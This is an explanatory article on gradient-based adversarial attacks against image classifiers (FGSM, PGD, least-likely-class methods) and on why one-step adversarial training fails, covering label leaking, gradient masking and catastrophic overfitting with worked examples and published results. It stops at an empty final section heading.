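# Iterative gradient attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, and how model capacity and regularisation affect robustness

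## What are adversarial examples, adversarial training and model capacity?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. It is usually a photograph in which every pixel has changed too little for a person to notice, but which the classifier now assigns to a different class. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, generates such inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. How well this works depends on the attack used in training and, as researchers have suspected since 2016, on the size of the network.

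Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. The idea of fooling a classifier is older. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work on spam filters in 2004, and credits a second group, led by Battista Biggio, with independently finding a gradient-based method in 2013. People were surprised by how little the changes resembled ordinary noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Accuracy was still 51%, although the digits were hardly readable. Optimised changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced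 accuracy to zero.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network does this by passing x through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers are its weights, or parameters, written together as θ. The last layer gives each label a probability, and the network predicts the label with the highest probability.

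The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the output fits the true label y. Most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

A gradient is a list of slopes. In ordinary training, the developer computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, known as backpropagation, also gives the slope with respect to each number in the input. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

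Three image datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. ImageNet is closer to real photography, with over a million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000.

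### What the attacker may do and know

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Researchers usually measure the change in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the biggest change to any single number in the input. If δ is the list of changes, then ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, green and blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly divide by 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each independently of the others. Each value has about 17 options, which makes too many combinations to try them all, so attackers use the gradient. Some papers write the same budget in pixel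 levels, as ε = 8.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended networks, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Such limits are meant to keep the true label the same for every image within the budget, so that any change of prediction counts as a mistake. MNIST allows a much larger budget, often 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper.

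These numbers are conventions, and not everyone accepts them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. A real attacker may also ignore the limit. NIST describes an attack on a road-sign classifier that used black and white stickers, which heavily alter only a few regions. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓ∞ changes necessary but not sufficient. The limit is useful for research because it gives every laboratory the same well-defined problem.

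A full threat model also includes what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network, including its weights, and computes gradients on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access, so they compute adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the target. This often works because separately trained networks make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues took images that all fooled one small MNIST network and gave them to another with narrower layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors on that second network.

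Robustness claims normally rest on white-box tests, in which the attacker has the target model's weights. This attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, and more, so a defence that withstands only transferred examples may just make the model's weaknesses harder to find without the weights.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a cheap replacement for the slow search of the year before. It computes the adversarial image x′ in one step:

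x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓ L, has one entry for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, which is +1 where raising the pixel value would raise the loss and −1 where lowering it would. Multiplying by ε makes each change as large as the budget allows. In practice the attacker also clips the result to keep every pixel value within the valid range.

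The formula follows from treating the loss as linear in the input. If the gradient is g, a small change δ raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term for each pixel value. The terms are independent, so the attacker maximises the sum by setting each δᵢ to +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of gᵢ. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ.

That sum explains why imperceptible changes to the input can change a model's output so much. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. The perturbation shifts the model's output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because its signs are unrelated to the weights.

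For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is the strongest possible attack within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is not linear, so a single step based on the gradient at the starting point can miss the worst image nearby. Iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

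### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that goal:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the innermost part of the expression, the attacker takes one image x with label y and picks the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The symbol E is the average of these worst-case losses over all images and labels. The developer picks the weights θ that make this average as small as possible.

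If the value of this objective is close to zero, almost no permitted change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. That guarantee requires finding the true maximum, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network in reasonable time. Adversarial training approximates a solution by alternating between the two halves of the problem. The developer takes a batch of training images, holds the weights fixed, and runs an attack on each image. Then the developer holds the altered images fixed and takes an ordinary training step on them with their correct labels. For the next batch, the developer computes new adversarial examples against the updated weights, because examples made for earlier weights may no longer fool the network.

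The worst δ changes whenever θ does, so the weight update might not help. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. For a smooth loss, the theorem implies that the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions because their loss functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The justification is therefore partly empirical, based on the steady fall in adversarial loss when they trained this way.

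Adversarial training recipes differ in their mix of clean and adversarial images, and even more in the attack they use. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial examples equal weight in the loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per batch, while an iterative attack needs one for every step. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with FGSM reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But if the training attack doesn't find the maximum loss, training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss against a better attack.

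### Accuracy, capacity and regularisation

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them. Strictly, an image should count only if no permitted change would fool the network, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report accuracy under a named attack and budget. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can lower it but not raise it.

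*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of defended networks, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of the 10,000 test images before the attack (clean accuracy) and 75.28% after it (robust accuracy), at 8/255. The attack was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods that has become the standard test.

A network's capacity is how complicated a function it can represent. Researchers usually raise it by adding layers (depth) or by adding filters, the pattern detectors within each layer (width). They often measure capacity by counting parameters, but the textbook chapter *Generalization* notes that the range of values the parameters can take also matters, and that very different kinds of model are hard to compare. Most studies of robustness avoid that difficulty by enlarging one design. They usually use the WideResNet, an image network whose name gives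 its dimensions. A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and 10 times the basic width. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer then has twice as many filters and each filter takes twice as many inputs.

A network with high capacity can fit its training images closely and still do worse on new ones. This gap between training error and test error is called overfitting. A regulariser is anything in training that restricts the solution to shrink the gap. A common one is weight decay, which penalises large weights.

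In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a linear classifier with very light weight decay had a training error of 6.7% and a test error of 7.4%. Extremely heavy weight decay removed the gap between the two, but the errors rose to 21.2% and 20%. The model was now too restricted to fit even its training data, which is called underfitting. A small network with two hidden layers, and so more capacity, made no training errors and misclassified 1.64% of the test images. It was much more accurate than the heavily restricted model, even though its test error was higher than its training error. Regularisation helps only when it prevents more error from overfitting than it adds by restricting the model.

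### The puzzle of 2016

Early work on adversarial training used small datasets such as MNIST. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet with Inception v3, a network of roughly 24 million parameters. They trained the network on one-step adversarial examples, and its accuracy under one-step attacks was close to its accuracy on clean images. But it remained vulnerable to iterative attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. When each pixel could change by up to 16 levels, accuracy was 73.9% under a one-step attack and 1.5% under the iterative version of that attack.

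The natural remedy was to train on iterative examples instead. Kurakin and colleagues tried this too, but it took considerable computation, produced no robustness, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean examples. They were not sure why, but suggested that resisting so large a class of inputs might require much larger models.

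## How does an iterative gradient attack find errors that a single step misses?

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, whereas an iterative attack can change direction as the gradient changes. Both attacks have the same limit on how much they can change each pixel, so the iterative attack's only advantage is better information about where to move within that limit.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

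Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method. It repeats FGSM with a small step size α:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. The clipping function moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Permitted values lie within ε of the original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a value that starts at 3 stays between 0 and 11.

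Projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted image.
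5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network.

Under the ℓ∞ limit, projection is the same as clipping each pixel value separately. The word "descent" is a little misleading, since the attacker climbs the loss, but this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss.

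Both methods push the image away from its true label without choosing a new one. On ImageNet this often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker looks up the class that the network considers least probable for the original image, y_LL, and lowers the loss for that label:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y_LL)) )

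A successful least-likely-class attack might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane. The method reduced accuracy more than the basic method did, even though its goal seems harder. When Kurakin and colleagues later compared the two on an undefended Inception v3, with a budget of 16 levels, the network classified 25.9% of images correctly under the basic method and only 0.7% under the least-likely-class method.

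### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the attacker may change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1. Let the loss be

L(a, b) = a + b − 3ab

Unlike a real cross-entropy loss, this toy version can be negative, but it is easy to follow by hand. The slope with respect to a is 1 − 3b, and the slope with respect to b is 1 − 3a, so the best direction to move each pixel depends on where the other one is.

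At the original image, (0, 0), the loss is 0 and both slopes are 1. FGSM raises both values by the full budget and arrives at (1, 1), where the loss is −1, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. The highest loss in the square is 3, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Smaller steps are not enough on their own. With α = 0.25, the first step from (0, 0) leads to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.3125 and both slopes are still positive. The second leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss has fallen to 0.25 and both slopes are −0.5. The third step goes back to (0.25, 0.25), and the attack alternates between these two points forever. Because a and b start equal and always change by the same amount, the attack never leaves the line a = b. The highest loss on that line is 1/3, at (1/3, 1/3). This is a saddle point, because the loss increases from there if the attack moves off the line to either side.

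A random start breaks the tie. From (0.1, −0.2), the same steps of 0.25 go like this:

| Move | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.45 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

The first move raises both values, as FGSM would. This takes a to 0.35, just past 1/3, so the slope for b becomes negative. From then on a rises and b falls. The fourth move would take a to 1.10, so projection returns it to 1. After six moves the attacker has reached the maximum.

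FGSM fails here because the loss is curved, so its slopes change as the attacker moves. On a linear loss, FGSM is the best attack. How much the curvature matters depends on the attacker's limit. If the limit were ε instead of 1, FGSM would reach (ε, ε), where the loss is 2ε − 3ε². For any ε up to 1/3, that is the true maximum, so one step is enough. Above 1/3, the corner (ε, −ε) has a higher loss, and above 2/3, FGSM lowers the loss from its starting value.

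Something similar happens on real networks. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier with a budget of 2 levels. Raising the budget to 32 made almost no further difference. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

Random starts help but don't guarantee success. In the two-pixel example, the attack still alternates endlessly from about 12% of random starting points, because both values jump over 1/3 on the same step. Restarts help because two independent runs both fail only about 1.4% of the time.

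Restarts matter even for a linear classifier once it has three classes. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input number. Lowering the number lets one wrong class win, while raising it brings the other wrong class closer to winning but never close enough within the budget. An attack that starts in the upper half of the allowed range gets stuck at the upper edge, so one run from a random start succeeds half the time and two runs succeed 75% of the time. The paper's remedy is to aim each run at a particular wrong class. For linear models, this always finds the worst case if every wrong class gets a run.

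### What each setting does

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the step size α is in the same units as the budget, which makes it easy to choose. Gowal and colleagues generally got more consistent results from Adam, an optimiser that adapts each step to recent gradients. In their tests, the usual combination of gradient signs, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about ε/10 was never the best option.

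If the step size is too small, the attack ends before it has raised the loss much. With a budget of ε and a step size of α, a pixel value that starts at one edge of its permitted range needs 2ε/α steps to reach the other. If the step size is too large, the attack repeatedly overshoots the maximum loss. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps for a budget of 16. They chose this number heuristically, to let the attack reach the edge of the permitted region while keeping the computation manageable. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels, taking seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

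The attacker has to project after every step. If they projected only at the end, the later steps would follow gradients computed at images outside the permitted set, and those gradients may point in the wrong direction for images inside it.

More steps help only while the attack is still making progress. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) showed that fixed-step PGD often gets caught in cycles on real networks, as in the two-pixel example. They saw these cycles on the boundary of the permitted region, where each step moves the image outside and projection brings it back, but not in the interior. PGD involves no randomness after its start, so once it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same steps forever. Stopping then gives exactly the same result as continuing, and it saved up to 96% of the computation.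 Most successful attacks need few steps. On an undefended ImageNet network, the median was three, although some images needed thousands.

An attacker cannot reliably tell from the size of the gradient whether a run has converged, because at a maximum on the boundary the loss may still be rising steeply in a forbidden direction. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) instead proposes measuring how much further the loss could rise within the permitted region if the current slopes held everywhere. A value of zero means that, judging by those slopes, no permitted move would raise the loss. In the two-pixel example, the measure is 8 at FGSM's endpoint, (1, 1), and 0 at the true maximum, (1, −1). But it is also 0 at the saddle point, (1/3, 1/3), so a low value does not prove that the attacker has found a maximum.

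The choice of loss can also defeat the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the true label approaches 1, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixel. On one CIFAR-10 defence this happened to almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work much better.

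Poorly chosen attack settings can make a weak network look strong. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested an MNIST network whose training had penalised large output scores, using a perturbation budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the default attack, which took 40 small steps from one start. Using 200 larger steps reduced accuracy to 39.0%, and adding 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%. The same changes reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

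### Where the runs end up

A deep network's loss depends on many inputs and can have many local maxima, points where no small permitted move raises the loss. PGD might therefore usually stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested whether it does on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

They first ran PGD 20 times on each of several images, from random points within the budget, and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose in much the same way each time and soon levelled off. Then they took five images from each dataset and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starts until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. Adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses than ordinary ones.

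The runs reached different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region would be, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The two-pixel example has a simple version of this pattern, with equal maxima in opposite corners and lower loss between them.

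Some of the perturbations that iterative attacks found pointed against the gradient at the original image. A tiny step along such a perturbation would lower the loss, but the full perturbation raises it. FGSM cannot find these perturbations because it changes each pixel in the direction given by the sign of the initial gradient.

### Is PGD as strong as any gradient attack?

From these results Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only the loss and its gradient would find significantly higher maxima of the loss. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

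The 100,000 restarts show only that PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points on ten images. If even one start in 10,000 had led to a much higher maximum, they would almost certainly have found it. But every run used the same loss and the same kind of step, so a weakness in either would have affected them all. The claim that no gradient attack does better than PGD was therefore an inference. They supported it by trying other attacks on their PGD-trained networks, and acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

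The conjecture has held up fairly well on those networks. Gowal and colleagues attacked the published models with their one-class-at-a-time method and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.03%, from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. On MNIST, ordinary PGD with better settings lowered accuracy from the reported 89.3% to 88.21%, slightly below the new method's result. Gaps of one or two percentage points are small, but they can change the ranking of closely matched defences.

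Croce and Hein ran a broader comparison with Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best image so far. On four well-known robust networks, fixed-step PGD levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD at all seven step sizes they tried, so it does not reliably find the best maxima available to a gradient attack. The effect on accuracy was modest, however. Across 43 defended networks, average accuracy under the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% with the most successful fixed-step version and 54.00% with Auto-PGD. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the step rule, since accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53% with a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the network's scores. Doldo and colleagues dispute even Auto-PGD's modest advantage, because in their tests it often did no better than a fixed step and sometimes did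 worse.

The conjecture does not hold for networks in general. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on single images for another of the defences they broke. For some images, only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake. The clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw is therefore a property of the networks they examined, and a defence can destroy it without removing the adversarial examples.

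Theory explains the clustering only in part. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that projected gradient ascent quickly gets close to a local maximum, with high probability, and that smaller inputs make the maxima more alike. Their proof covers a two-layer network with random, untrained weights, a squared-error loss and a small budget measured by straight-line distance. The number of hidden units must grow with the number of inputs to the power 2.5, which is about 17 million for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The result makes PGD's success less surprising, but it does not cover the trained networks that people attack.

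Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 images for each of three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The loss levelled off before the last step, as it had for Mądry and colleagues. But the recorded runs used only one starting point per image, so the study cannot show whether different starts reach similar losses.

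Durgule also argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2, which weakens the comparison. At 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar losses.

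A stricter test compares PGD with the true worst case. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote small networks as systems of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the budget. The table gives their results for one small MNIST architecture, trained separately for each budget with a method that minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column, calculated from their figures, covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack but that some permitted change could make it misclassify.

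| Budget | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

For a small PGD-trained network at a budget of 0.1, PGD found an error of 9.03% and the solver found 9.74%. The gap shows that a network can resist PGD on an image that still has an adversarial example within the budget. It does not refute the conjecture, because the solver is not a first-order attack and better PGD settings might have narrowed the gap. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an image when its nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit of the budget.

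## Why does training on one-step attacks fail against iterative ones?

The 2016 ImageNet network scored 73.9% under a one-step attack and 1.5% under the iterative version with the same budget. Later research traced this failure to the network's gradients. Training can change them so that the one-step attack stops producing difficult images, even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original images.

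### The 2016 ImageNet study

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each processing batches of 32 photographs. In every batch they replaced 16 photographs with adversarial versions, and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of a clean image in the loss. They drew a new perturbation budget for each adversarial image, between 0 and 16 pixel levels, with small values more likely than large ones, because networks trained with a single fixed budget had resisted only attacks of that size.

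The training attack was the least-likely-class method with a single step of size ε. Training raised accuracy against this attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at a budget of 16. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, which the paper tentatively attributes to regularisation, and a slightly deeper network lost less. The table shows accuracy under the two iterative attacks.

| Budget | Steps | Least-likely-class, ordinary training | Least-likely-class, adversarial training | Basic iterative, ordinary training | Basic iterative, adversarial training |
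|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 23.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 5.5% | 7.5% | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| 8 | 10 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 20 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training helped a little against the least-likely-class attack, but the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the basic iterative method at every budget.

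These were weak attacks by later standards, with at most 20 small steps and no random starts. The 23.2% in the last row reflects the basic method's weakness more than the network's robustness, since the other attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image. More steps or restarts could only have lowered the network's measured robustness.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM, which uses the true label to compute its perturbation. The attack raised this network's accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8.

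They called this label leaking. FGSM changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the true label. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

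Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was rare there. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy still fell.

To fix this, they proposed attacks that don't use the true label. For testing, they suggested running FGSM with the network's predicted label. This version worked poorly for training. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on it scored 40.0% under ordinary FGSM with a budget of 16, compared with 36.7% for a network with no adversarial training. Training on one-step attacks aimed at a random class gave 72.5%, and aiming at the least likely class gave 72.2%, so they recommended those two attacks.

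Label leaking inflates accuracy under FGSM, but it cannot explain why one-step training fails against iterative attacks. The network that scored 73.9% failed against them even though it had trained on the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, and its accuracy under that attack stayed below its clean accuracy.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network and found a different cause. The min-max objective minimises the loss at the worst permitted image, whereas one-step training minimises it only at the image the one-step attack produces. The network can reach a low loss there by becoming robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much, or by developing a loss surface so curved near the original image that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless image. The second is a form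 of gradient masking. The two-pixel example had such a loss surface, because FGSM moved to a corner where the loss was lower than at the start.

Several measurements pointed to masking. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues found that the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also reduced the cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat around each image.

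The most direct test was a one-step attack with a random first move. It randomly shifts each pixel value up or down by 8 levels, computes the gradient at the new image and uses the remaining 8 levels for a step towards the least likely class. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step iterative attack, which computes a gradient before each step, reached only 58.3%, so on this network a random first move worked better than one based on the gradient at the original image.

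Results from transfer attacks point to the same problem. One-step examples computed on four other networks produced error rates of 35.2% to 36.3% on the adversarially trained network, while examples computed on its own gradients produced 26.6%. A white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one suggests a problem with the gradients. Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other targets, producing an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it.

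Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot weaken those examples because it does not affect the gradients used to generate them. With three such networks, the error rate of Inception v3 under the worst of their transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while its error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. White-box iterative attacks worked about as well as before, so the method protected only against attackers without access to the weights.

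### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a network trained on one-step attacks could become robust to PGD and then abruptly lose that robustness, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
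|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best one-step version took 12 minutes to train and the PGD version took 69, so a random start and a well-chosen step size recovered most of the robustness in about a sixth of the training time. Clean accuracy did not show which networks had collapsed.

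*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked such a collapse during training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The 86.7% is slightly above the clean accuracy of the collapsed network in the first row of the table, which suggests some label leaking as well.

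They explained the collapse with a measure called gradient alignment. It is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is the random change. If the loss is linear within the budget, the gradient is the same everywhere, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst image. Before the collapse, the alignment was 0.95 and PGD's average loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's, so one-step training approximated the min-max objective well. Within one epoch, the alignment fell to 0.05 and FGSM no longer found damaging images. From then on, training on its images did little to make the network robust again.

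Wong and colleagues thought that random starts worked by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM moves every pixel to the edge of its range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel to the edge. The network's robust accuracy was 50.64%, about the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training, so added variety does not explain why random starts work.

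They argued instead that a random start makes the perturbation smaller on average, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the typical perturbation per pixel is about 7/255. With α = 16/255, it is the full 8/255, because a step that long takes every pixel to an edge of the allowed range wherever it started. Training with a random start collapsed at this step size. As a check, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 and no randomness, and accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random-start method.

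A random start therefore only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger budgets.

The collapse can also happen in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

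Wong and colleagues suggested that catastrophic overfitting might explain earlier failures of one-step training. This is plausible for Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 ImageNet network, whose gradients showed the same symptoms, but they did not report accuracy against iterative attacks during training. Later ImageNet results are mixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in FGSM training with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs and training without one did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. The 2016 study used budgets of up to 16/255.

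### Remedies and newer explanations

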